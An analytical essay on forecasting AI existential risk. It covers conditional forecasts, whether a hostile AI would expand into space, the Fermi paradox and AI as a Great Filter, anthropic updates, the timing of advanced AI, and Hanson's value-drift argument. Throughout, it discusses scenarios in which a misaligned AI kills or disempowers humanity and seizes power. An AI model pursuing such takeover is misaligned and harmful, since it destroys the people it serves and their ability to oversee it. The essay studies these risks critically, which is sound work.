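An official who wants to reduce the risk needs to know what would change it. Conditional forecasts can provide that, but triplets and ranges don't. The 2026 expert panel's median probability of mass death by 2100 was 2% after slow AI progress and 10% after rapid progress, which at least shows that the experts' estimates depend on the speed of progress. A single probability would not show this difference.

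Forecasts conditional on a policy are even more useful, because people can agree about them while disagreeing about the overall risk. Suppose two safety measures cost the same. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried expert who puts it at 25% agree that the first measure would cut the risk by a tenth and the second by three-tenths. Both should prefer the second, and the government can choose it without deciding whose estimate is right. It would still need a view of the overall risk to decide whether either measure is worth its cost.

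Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as predictions of what a policy would *cause*. Suppose a new regulation would cut the risk by a fifth in any circumstances, but governments are much more likely to adopt it after an alarming accident:

| | Chance | Chance of regulation | Risk without regulation | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 20% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| No accident | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.8% |

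A forecaster who knows all this should give a 5.8% risk if the government adopts the regulation and 1.2% if it doesn't. The regulation seems to make catastrophe almost five times as likely because its adoption usually means an accident has already happened. Similarly, the gap between the panel's 10% and 2% isn't an estimate of how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk, since progress might be slow because governments are careful or because the technology is difficult.

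Organizers can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the government decides by tossing a coin, so that its choice is not evidence about the danger. They can also ask how the policy would affect smaller accidents in the next few years, which would let them check some of the answers. But the government will either adopt the policy or not, so organizers can score only one forecast in each pair.

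## Would an AI catastrophe stop expansion from Earth, or only human expansion?

Humans will settle other stars only if they first avoid an existential catastrophe and then make the journey. A person's P(doom) covers only part of the first condition. It also does not measure how likely AI would be to spread through space in place of the humans it had killed or disempowered.

### Four outcomes

Over the very long run, expansion from Earth could turn out in four ways:

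- Humans lead it. Machines may do the traveling, as long as they carry out human plans or are successors that humans have chosen.
- AI leads it and humans survive. People might even travel along, but with no say in where they go.
- AI expands after humans have died out.
- Nothing from Earth expands.

The chance of the first outcome is the product of two factors:

P(human-led expansion) = P(no existential catastrophe) × P(human-led expansion, given no existential catastrophe)

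The first factor covers any catastrophe before settlements can survive without Earth, so it depends partly on whether the danger falls once advanced AI exists. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and other causes have a 5% chance if AI doesn't. The first factor is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The chance of human-led expansion is about 77% if the second factor is 90%, but less than 9% if the second factor is 10%.

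The formula works only if a permanent failure to leave Earth doesn't itself count as an existential catastrophe. Otherwise, the second factor would be 100% by definition. The formula also leaves out the case of a permanent human dictatorship that spreads to other stars, which would be both an existential catastrophe and an expansion led by humans.

A P(doom) of 10% doesn't determine how likely people are to expand beyond Earth if they avoid catastrophe. They might prefer to stay, or they might become too few to leave. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that shrinking populations keep technological civilizations from spreading.

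P(doom) doesn't determine the chance that something from Earth expands. Two people could both put P(doom) at 10%, ignore other catastrophes, and still estimate that chance very differently. The first might think that humans will probably expand if they can, and that an AI catastrophe would usually be a takeover by systems that then spread. The second might think that humans will probably stay, and that the likeliest catastrophe is a pathogen someone designs with AI's help, which would leave nothing able to build a spacecraft.

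| Outcome | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lead the expansion | 72% | 9% |
| AI leads it and humans survive | 4% | 0% |
| AI expands without humans | 5% | 1% |
| Nothing expands | 19% | 90% |

The chance that something from Earth expands is 81% for the first person and 10% for the second.

### Is expansion physically possible?

The second factor would be zero if the laws of physics ruled out the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that they don't, and that even other galaxies are within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and to automate any task they can perform. Their plan has four steps:

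1. Robots build one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet and throw material into orbit around the Sun.
2. Factories turn the material into mirrors and generators, which send more power back to the mine. If each round takes five years, the growth is fast enough to use up Mercury in about 31 years. The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's light.
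3. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies.
4. Each probe slows down with a rocket and releases a 30-gram *replicator*, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from local rock. It then launches probes of its own.

Fission rockets travelling at half the speed of light could carry the probes to about 116 million galaxies. Fusion rockets at 80% of the speed of light could carry them to 762 million. The fusion launches would need the most energy, but still only six hours of the swarm's power. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years, still very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

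Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the plan, and their results are very sensitive to both. A fission rocket that can stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes. If the engine were half as efficient, the rocket would have to weigh about 9,600 tonnes. They calculate that if probes travel to the most distant galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, about 31 must set out for one to survive collisions with dust. If dangerous dust were ten times as common, more than 700 trillion would have to set out, by the same equation.

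Nearby stars are much easier to reach. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer of space near Earth in nine hours. Such probes could reach stars 100 light-years away in about 10,000 years and cross the galaxy in about 10 million. The energy figure excludes slowing down at the destination, which is far less demanding at that speed.

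Nobody has built a replicator, so these are calculations about what physics allows, not forecasts. They also assume that AI operates the replicator. A ship with human couples, life support and a factory could do the same job, but would weigh thousands of tonnes. People might be able to travel as data instead. If computers could run copies of human brains, a gram of diamond could in theory store the population of Britain along with most of the world's data. The technology that makes expansion possible with few resources therefore suits machines much better than human bodies, and an AI that had killed its makers could use it just as well as they could.

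Armstrong and Sandberg point out that expansion into space doesn't require a whole civilization to agree. Some groups would go for religious or moral reasons, others to escape a dominant power or to protect themselves against disasters at home. A government that wanted to stop them might have to send its own probes first. This is a good reason to expect expansion from a society with many independent groups and plenty of energy, but it is less persuasive if one government or one AI controls every launch site.

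### Spreading at all and spreading well

An aligned civilization and a hostile AI might both fill the galaxy, so raising the chance that something from Earth expands isn't the same as raising the chance of a good future. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming...*, Maxime Riché makes this distinction. Riché writes for longtermists, who judge actions mainly by their effects on the far future, and divides the usual goal of AI safety into two parts:

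P(aligned expansion) = P(expansion) × P(aligned, given expansion)

Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic mostly raises the chance that a civilization from Earth expands, while alignment research mostly raises the value it creates if it does. Riché thinks alignment research deserves more of the effort because aliens may use the resources that humanity doesn't. He assumes that other civilizations would eventually claim 84% of the resources Earth's could have reached, and would create 90% as much value from them. If nothing from Earth expanded, aliens would then still create about 75% of the value.

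In Riché's more optimistic scenario, alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding. Aligned AI always leads to expansion, while misaligned AI spreads half the time. The probability that something from Earth expands is therefore 75%, and two-thirds of that probability comes from aligned AI. If an aligned expansion is worth 1 and a misaligned one 0, a future in which nothing leaves Earth is worth 0 without aliens and 75% of two-thirds, or 0.5, with them.

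| Change | Gain if there are no aliens | Gain if aliens recover 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's civilization expands instead of dying out in a pandemic | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays home instead of spreading | 0 | 0.5 |

When the comparison accounts for aliens, stopping a hostile AI from leaving Earth becomes worth three times as much as preventing the pandemic. Riché calls this kind of work "Plan B". One version is training early AI systems not to want to colonize space.

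I put little weight on the 75%. The 84% depends on a decision theory in which we choose on behalf of exact copies of ourselves elsewhere in the universe. Crowded universes contain the most copies, so they count for more in the decision. Riché describes the 90% as a speculative guess, and it rests partly on the argument that we know too little about alien values to expect them to be much worse than ours. That argument is close to the principle of indifference and has the same weaknesses. The table also leaves out the billions of people whom a pandemic would kill now.

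The distinction between the chance of expansion and the chance that an expansion is aligned matters even if there are no aliens. A safeguard could prevent a disaster that would have destroyed both humans and AI, but a misaligned AI could then survive and spread. In that case, the safeguard would raise the first chance and lower the second. P(doom) would stay the same, because both futures count as doom.

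### AI and the empty sky

If expansion takes so few resources, another civilization should have done it already. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and many planets are much older than Earth. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, a civilization that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. Astronomers have found no sign of one, and this mismatch is called the *Fermi paradox*.

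One response is that one or more steps on the way from lifeless planet to visible civilization are extremely improbable. The economist Robin Hanson named this obstacle the *Great Filter*, and Nick Bostrom calls it a "probability barrier" in *Where Are They?* Humanity has already passed the barrier if it comes early, for example at the origin of life. If it comes late, most civilizations at our stage fail, and ours probably will too.

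The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI is a late filter. Superintelligence may arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. If every civilization develops the two in that order, AI can destroy it while it still lives on one planet. Garrett estimates that civilizations last 100 to 200 years after they begin sending radio signals. In an article for The Conversation, Garrett gives less than 100 years, counting from 1960 to the possible arrival of superintelligence in 2040.

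Garrett tests the idea with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which communicating civilizations appear by the time they last. With optimistic assumptions about biology, one appears in the Milky Way every hundred years:

number of civilizations = 0.01 per year × lifetime in years

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilizations at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing. But the number would be the same if intelligent life were a thousand times rarer and civilizations lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years. Garrett notes that biologists' estimates of how common intelligent life is are often many orders of magnitude below the optimistic ones. The lack of signals is therefore compatible with AI as the filter, but hardly favors it over intelligent life being rare.

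The bigger problem is that the AI might survive. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) argues that an AI that destroyed its makers would spread across the universe, so if one had arisen elsewhere, we should either see it or already be dead. Hanson had made the same point. Garrett even says that machine civilizations would be especially suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy.

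The filter would have to be extremely reliable at Garrett's own rate of one new civilization every hundred years. At that rate, 50 million would have appeared in the Milky Way over the past five billion years. If only one in a million of them had left behind an AI that spread, there would have been 50 such expansions, each with ample time to cross the galaxy.

In The Conversation, Garrett suggests that a war between autonomous weapons could destroy the AI systems along with humanity. Riché gives more reasons why an AI might end humanity without replacing it. Killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and then keeping the power stations running. Conflicts between AI systems might move too fast for careful planning. Developers may also train systems not to care about their own survival or the distant future. These accounts are plausible for Earth and are a good reason to include "nothing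 expands" among the possible outcomes of an AI catastrophe, but they are much less convincing as an explanation of 50 million failures in a row.

Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar objection to every theory in which civilizations destroy themselves. For such a theory to work, the disaster must always happen before the first probes leave, and the time between inventing dangerous technologies and launching probes could be as short as a few decades. Some civilizations might also settle their own solar system before they develop the riskiest technologies. They call the weakness of these theories "good news for our own outlook".

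The objection to Garrett is incomplete, because a fast-moving AI would be hard to see before it arrived. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, model civilizations that expand at a speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light. Of those whose light has had time to reach us, a share of v³ would already have reached us too. The rest, which we could see while they were still on their way, would make up 87.5% at half the speed of light but only 3% at 99%. At such high speeds, anyone still alive would usually see no sign of hostile AI, even if it was spreading through the universe.

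*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* gives two possible explanations, both stated in its title, for why we see no sign of alien civilizations. A commenter suggests a third, that nothing able to copy itself can survive a trip between stars. None of the three implies that AI is any more dangerous to humanity.

### Quiet machines and machines that stay home

*The Great Filter hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, argues that machines probably never become conscious, because conscious machines would have colonized the universe and we see no such colonies. But machines don't need to be conscious to spread. Armstrong and Sandberg describe an acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns, and acorns aren't conscious. The absence of such colonies suggests at most that machines which spread visibly are rare.

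Ivliev thinks that AI would expand, but in ways that are hard to detect. The main threshold in this account is an industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend without supplies from home. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. Civilizations that cross the threshold would send small probes with archives, instruments and perhaps frozen embryos. They would not need to surround stars with collectors, so telescopes that look for the waste heat of such structures would miss these civilizations.

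The paper is partly a reply to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in May 2026 that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire, since the usual motives for one are prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about the empire, but thinks a backup copy of civilization is worth having whenever:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilization confined to one place, V is the value the civilization puts on its survival, and c is the cost of the probes. Because c is tiny, almost any concern for survival would be enough to justify sending them. Ivliev adds that not every civilization has to reason this way, since one old civilization could fill a large region.

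That last step works for the galaxy but not for Earth. If each of 100 independent civilizations has a 5% chance of expanding, the chance that at least one does is over 99%, but the chance that ours does is still 5%. An AI whose only goal is to finish a limited task may put no value on surviving for a billion years, in which case V is zero and the AI doesn't expand beyond Earth.

The possibility of quiet expansion also weakens the evidence Ivliev relies on. Ivliev concludes that no old civilization near us ever crossed the threshold, because nobody has found alien artifacts. But Ivliev says searches for artifacts remain underdeveloped and recommends looking on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits. Until someone has searched those places properly, the lack of finds is only weak evidence against small, inactive probes.

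### Olson and Ord's update

Our existence may itself be evidence about expansion. Olson and Ord define q as the fraction of civilizations at humanity's present stage that go on to expand between galaxies. They then use the *Self-Indication Assumption*, under which people reason as though they were randomly selected from all *possible* observers. This makes a universe more probable the more observers it contains in our situation.

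Our situation is that we arose in a part of space that nobody had already taken. If expanding civilizations fill every galaxy they reach, new ones can't arise there. So the more often civilizations expand, the less room remains for latecomers like us. Suppose civilizations at our stage appear at a rate γ. The number that find themselves in empty space today is then proportional to:

γ × e^(−γqv³s)

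The exponential is the share of space that is still empty, and s is a constant that reflects when habitable planets formed. Nobody knows γ to within many powers of ten, so Olson and Ord initially give each power of ten the same probability. This makes the prior (the probability before considering the evidence) proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up the result over all possible rates gives:

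∫ e^(−γqv³s) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

Probability therefore shifts toward smaller values of q. A prior P(q) becomes proportional to P(q)/q, and a prior on speed, P(v), becomes proportional to P(v)/v³.

Take someone who thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of civilizations expand:

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| P(q)/q | 5 | 0.56 | |
| After the update | 90% | 10% | 0.18 |

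If one in ten civilizations expands, nine times as many can appear in empty space as if nine in ten expand, so the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of one in ten. The chance that humanity's civilization expands then falls from 50% to 18%.

Olson and Ord show that the estimated chance of passing each independent obstacle that every civilization must pass also falls. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of expanding after survival, the estimates of both chances fall. They conclude that the argument unavoidably raises our estimate of existential risk.

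The size of the change depends on both a person's P(doom) and how uncertain they are about the share of civilizations that survive AI. Suppose two people both give AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity and leaving nothing that can expand. One is sure that every civilization faces exactly this 10% risk. The other is 91% confident that 99% of civilizations survive AI, and 9% confident that only 1% do. After the update, the first person's estimate is still 10%, because they considered only one survival rate, while the second person's rises to about 90%.

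But q counts any expansion that a civilization starts, including one by an AI that has killed its makers. A theory in which 80% of civilizations expand under their own control and 10% fall to an AI that expands gives q = 0.9, and so does a theory with those two percentages reversed. The update therefore doesn't favor either theory, although humans would do well under the first and terribly under the second. Olson and Ord's argument is a reason to worry more about catastrophes after which nothing expands from Earth. It lowers the probability of every kind of expansion, so it isn't a reason to expect takeovers by an AI that expands.

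The result also depends on how expansion works. In the model, civilizations appear at random, spread at a steady speed in all directions, and stop only where they meet one another or where the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach. The result also requires them to keep new civilizations from arising in the space they occupy. Probes of Ivliev's kind, which leave living worlds alone, wouldn't prevent new civilizations, so expansion would leave as much room for later civilizations as staying home would. Someone certain that intergalactic travel is impossible would also have no reason to update.

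Many philosophers reject the Self-Indication Assumption. Bostrom's best-known objection is a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, since the philosopher has done no physics. The example is a strong reason not to change a probability from 50% to 18% because of this assumption alone, though it isn't decisive, since other rules for reasoning from one's own existence also have strange consequences.

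Olson and Ord accept that the assumption may be wrong and propose a test. By their formula, someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one arguing for a top speed of 10% of the speed of light and the other for 90%, should be 99.9% sure of the slower speed. They therefore expect trouble for Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny spacecraft to a nearby star at 20% of the speed of light. If much faster craft prove practical, their warning about human survival would also lose its support. Starshot's failure would be weaker evidence in their favor, because ambitious spacecraft run into trouble for many ordinary reasons.

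Their estimate of q would stay the same whether or not astronomers found intelligent life elsewhere. It would return to its original value only after a successful expansion from Earth, and by then humanity would no longer need the warning.

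## Does advanced AI change the chance of human expansion, or only when the danger comes?

Someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and still deny that building it soon makes human expansion less likely. On the *timing-only view*, people will eventually build superhuman AI and will face its danger once, when they first build it. Building it earlier brings the danger forward but doesn't increase it. Similarly, a patient who needs an operation with a 10% death rate has the same chance of surviving it this year as in five years.

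The view depends on the assumption that people will build advanced AI sooner or later. If they would otherwise build it in 2080, humanity faces the same 10% danger by building it in 2030. But if they would otherwise never build it, building it adds a danger they could have avoided.

### Building now or in 50 years

McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares possible arrival dates for superintelligence by separating state risk, which builds up every year, from transition risk, which people face once. McAleese expects total existential risk to stop rising soon after superintelligence appears, because it will either have caused a catastrophe or be aligned and powerful enough to prevent catastrophes from all other causes.

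Waiting therefore has a cost, which is more years of exposure to everything else. If r is the transition risk, s is the yearly risk from other causes and T is the number of years before anyone builds the AI, then:

chance of surviving the transition = (1 − s)^T × (1 − r)

Suppose the transition risk is 10% and other risks are 0.05% a year. Building advanced AI now gives a 90% chance of surviving the transition. Waiting 50 years without reducing the transition risk gives a 0.9995^50 × 0.9, or 87.8%, chance of surviving both the wait and the transition. Waiting improves the odds only if the transition risk falls below about 7.7%, so 50 years of safety research would have to remove just under a quarter of that risk.

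Waiting lowers the chance of survival by 2.2 points only if AI ends the other risks. If those risks continue at the same rate after AI arrives, people who build it now have a 0.9 × 0.975, or 87.8%, chance of surviving both the transition and the next 50 years, the same as if they wait. The table gives the chance that humanity has survived both the transition and the other dangers 50 years from now.

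| Assumption | Build now | Build in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned, and other risks continue after AI | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Nothing learned, and AI ends the other risks | 90% | 87.8% |
| Research halves the transition risk, and AI ends the other risks | 90% | 92.7% |
| Waiting raises the transition risk to 15%, and AI ends the other risks | 90% | 82.9% |

The timing-only view is exactly right only in the top row.

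Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a mathematical version of the view. They treat technological progress as a series of experiments, any of which could end civilization. With safety policy held fixed, the danger at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the danger at each moment by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to complete the same experiments, so the total danger changes by a factor of:

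2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total, as the timing-only view requires. Doubling the speed raises the total by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

A value of 1 fits experiments whose individual risks don't depend on how many others are running. That independence seems doubtful for AI. If companies train new systems twice as fast, the people who look for dangerous behavior have half as long to examine each one, which suggests a value above 1. But some precautions cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same no matter how many biology laboratories are operating.

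### Whether safety work keeps pace

Delaying advanced AI may give people time to learn how to make it safer. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters at about 0.003% a year, so each year of delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. On these figures, building at once would be safer only if the other dangers reached about 2% a year.

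The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that research lowers the transition risk by one percentage point a year, which McAleese calls very uncertain. But delay can be worthwhile even if research is far less productive. With a 10% transition risk and other risks of 0.05% a year, delay breaks even when research lowers the transition risk by only 0.045 percentage points a year.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. Using the current model carries one danger, and training a stronger one carries another. A pause in development stops only the danger from training. Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, roughly the chance of catastrophe per month, and adds it up over time. If developers later resume at the same pace, a month's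 pause reduces the total by about:

mA − w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from existing systems during the pause. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds danger. In Gan's main scenario, a pause at the start has m = 0.086, A = 1.386 and w = 0.002, so it removes about 50 times as much hazard as it adds. By month 16 of an 18-month development period, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the existing model is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead.

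Gan's calculation can't show that safety research is this productive. Its value for m comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that strict safety rules and up to a year of delay could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

The AI Futures Project rejects the view that advanced AI changes only when the danger comes. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the example with a 10% transition risk, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut that risk to below about 9.5%.

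One objection to delay is that the most useful safety work may be impossible until more powerful systems exist. McAleese expects research to become more relevant closer to superintelligence, because researchers will know which techniques its builders are likely to use. Gan finds that if stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and half of the earlier knowledge stops being useful, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the start of the period to its ninth month. This is a good argument against pausing too early, but it implies that the transition risk depends on what people do before they cross the threshold.

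Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the risk also depends partly on market structure and on the institutions that shape how companies trade speed against safety. A delay that let ten more companies join the race could make the transition more dangerous, even if researchers learned a lot in the meantime.

### Dangers that AI could end or leave behind

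A superintelligence that people could trust might protect them from engineered pandemics and the dangers of other new technologies. By Ord's estimates, these dangers carry a risk of about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. If humanity faces them first and AI afterwards, its chance of surviving both is 0.92 × 0.9, or 82.8%. If AI comes first and removes the other dangers, the chance is 90%. McAleese calls the strategy of developing AI first "reordering".

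The objection is that hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. In this example, reordering is no longer worthwhile if the rush raises the risk from AI above 17.2%. McAleese would rather slow the other dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would improve the order without rushing AI. This would be safer, but it requires governments and companies to cooperate on several technologies at once.

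Two dangers count against a bolder version of the same hope, considered in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that people can leave every problem except alignment for superintelligence to solve. An AI that obeys its owner could help a government make weapons as readily as vaccines. Less capable systems could also help someone make a pathogen before any superintelligence is available to stop it.

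Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a broader case for speed. If danger comes from having a certain level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, provided a safer level lies ahead. In one of their simulations, humanity has a 65% chance of long-run survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Their 2025 revision concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high. These results are about technology in general, and in the 2024 version they warn that the results don't apply to speeding up some technologies while leaving others behind, which a race to build AI might do.

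AI could also leave a lasting danger. McAleese's worst case is that computer hardware becomes so cheap and powerful that anyone can build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Humanity could then survive the first superintelligence and still face a yearly risk that somebody will build a hostile one. If this risk is 0.1% a year and people need another 200 years to establish settlements that can survive without Earth, their chance of getting that far is 0.9 × 0.999^200, or about 74%, instead of 90%.

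This lowers the chance of expansion compared with a world in which the danger from AI ends at the transition. It isn't by itself a reason to prefer that AI arrive later, because the 200 dangerous years would begin whenever it arrived. McAleese thinks the first aligned superintelligence could probably prevent later ones from doing harm. But an AI able to stop everyone on Earth from building a rival would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and if they could never be removed, that could itself be an existential catastrophe.

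### Whether expansion needs AI

Some longtermists worry that humanity will never develop advanced AI. They argue that interstellar settlement may require it, both to operate self-replicating probes and to do research that would otherwise take millennia. Without it, people might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, in conditions much like today's, until a supervolcano or an asteroid killed them. In their view, permanent stagnation would be almost as bad as extinction, because those extra years would matter little compared with the loss of an interstellar future.

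If this is right, AI could increase the chance of expansion despite its danger. Suppose that with AI, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of expanding if it survives, which gives a 45% chance of expansion overall. Suppose that without AI, it has a 99% chance of surviving but only a 2% chance of expanding if it survives, which gives about 2% overall. With these numbers, giving up AI would improve the odds of expansion only if the probability of an AI catastrophe exceeded 96%.

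The 2% figure is the weak point. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for reaching other galaxies needs a lot of automation, but machines that mine, build and copy themselves may not need superhuman general intelligence. Humans also have a long time to work on the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. That implies at least an 89% chance of surviving them for 100,000 years, about 20 times as long as recorded history. Slow research could achieve a lot in that time, if people didn't destroy themselves first.

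Even if expansion requires AI, a society that builds it in 2080 meets that requirement just as well as one that builds it in 2030. This requirement is a reason not to delay AI only if a temporary halt could become permanent. With the numbers above, a 5% chance of a halt becoming permanent would lower the probability of expansion by about two percentage points.

### Hanson's argument from drifting values

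Robin Hanson, the economist who named the Great Filter, argues that much of what people fear from AI would happen without it. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson writes that most people's problems with AI are really problems with the future, which AI may only bring sooner. A person might hope to keep AI from replacing humans with beings whose values are alien to us. Hanson thinks our own descendants would do much the same:

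- Human values have changed greatly, because culture shapes them and culture keeps changing. People today think very differently from their distant ancestors about religion, family and authority.
- Change has sped up. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a paraphrase of several of Hanson's conversations, Hanson says the economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every 1,000 years a few centuries ago.
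- Longer lives will bring more generations into conflict with one another. Later generations will be richer and more capable, so they will usually win.

So people with values we would find strange would end up in charge even if nobody ever built AI. Hanson also regards AIs as descendants. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that they are, because humans now pass on most of their "genes" (in the broad sense of whatever shapes behavior) through culture, and AIs absorb that culture from us.

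*To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI* (Hanson, 2023) compares stopping AI until people can fully control its values to stopping anyone from leaving Earth. Someone loyal to Earth might want to keep people from leaving because settlers would grow apart from Earth's people, outnumber them and eventually dominate them. Hanson thinks both restrictions reflect the same kind of partiality. The comparison is uncomfortable for anyone who wants humans to settle the galaxy but keep today's values, because settlers who wait decades or centuries for a reply from Earth would probably develop their own cultures.

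Lantz also paraphrases a conversation with Katja Grace, lead author of the AI Impacts survey, in which Hanson's main fear is that people will work together to prevent such changes and so become a "quiet" civilization that never leaves the solar system. Hanson would prefer an expanding civilization with very strange values.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a related objection to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, they argue that we can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want once it is powerful, so AI will probably want things incompatible with our survival. Hanson replies that the same argument would also count against any descendants shaped by new circumstances, including human ones. Some readers answered that AI would change faster. Hanson doubts that speed matters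 when it is measured by the clock rather than by how much the people or machines involved experience along the way.

### Replies to Hanson

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that human values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, and concludes that people who care about the future have more reason to steer it. The prospect of such drift is no reason to stop worrying about AI.

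Hanson's side can point out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any beings would be glad that nobody had stopped them from having their values, even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values after careful reflection. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, then abolishing it was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson can't defend past changes in values this way, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with them. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about one generation controlling the values of the next.

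The amount of drift is also disputed. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) agrees that no generation has really chosen its future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states and widespread slavery would follow. He therefore finds "losing control of our future" an unclear description of what AI threatens. Clearer versions are that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future for the first time.

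But Garfinkel also thinks that human biology strongly favors certain values, and that AI systems need not share this bias. According to Lantz's paraphrase, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar view and would be mostly content with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. If biology limits how far human values can drift, an AI takeover could produce a future that human descendants never would.

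Hanson expects AI to stay fairly close to us because companies will design it to fill human roles. Carlsmith thinks this argument moves too quickly from AI that fits into the economy to AI that has humanlike values. History shows that human brains can support many different cultures, but this doesn't settle the matter because all of those cultures had human brains in common.

Killing people is also a different harm from gradual change. A commenter on Hanson's 2023 essay wrote that people fear slaughter or desperate misery, often as a side effect of another species' expansion, and would fear replacement much less if it were peaceful. Values can change completely over a thousand years while every generation lives out its life and raises the next, but a violent takeover in 2035 would kill people who are alive today. The speed of change therefore matters even if both paths lead to the same civilization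 by 3035.

Hanson answers that law and social pressure will restrain AIs, as they restrain humans. Carlsmith doubts that these would be enough if AIs held most of the military and economic power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson's view by pointing out that clever people don't unite against everyone else, and AIs may not either. Every AI invited to join a plot could expose it. This is a fair reason to lower the probability of a violent takeover, but it doesn't reduce the harm a takeover would do.

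### The premises that decide the matter

Hanson's argument and its critics partly disagree about what should count as a successful expansion:

| What people want to spread | Human descendants with very different values | AI that has seized power |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from Earth | Counts | Counts |
| Humans or successors they have chosen | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A civilization that people today would endorse | Doesn't count | Counts only if its values are close enough to ours |

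Suppose someone wants a civilization that people today would endorse. If they are sure that human values will drift too far anyway, AI mostly changes when that hope is lost, because a takeover can't do much to lower a chance that is already close to zero. But if the chance of such drift is 60%, the chance of an endorsed civilization is at most 40% without AI, and a 10% risk of a takeover by AI with alien values lowers that limit to 36%. For someone who wants humans or their chosen successors to spread, the same risk removes 10% of a chance that drift had not reduced, because drifted descendants would still count.

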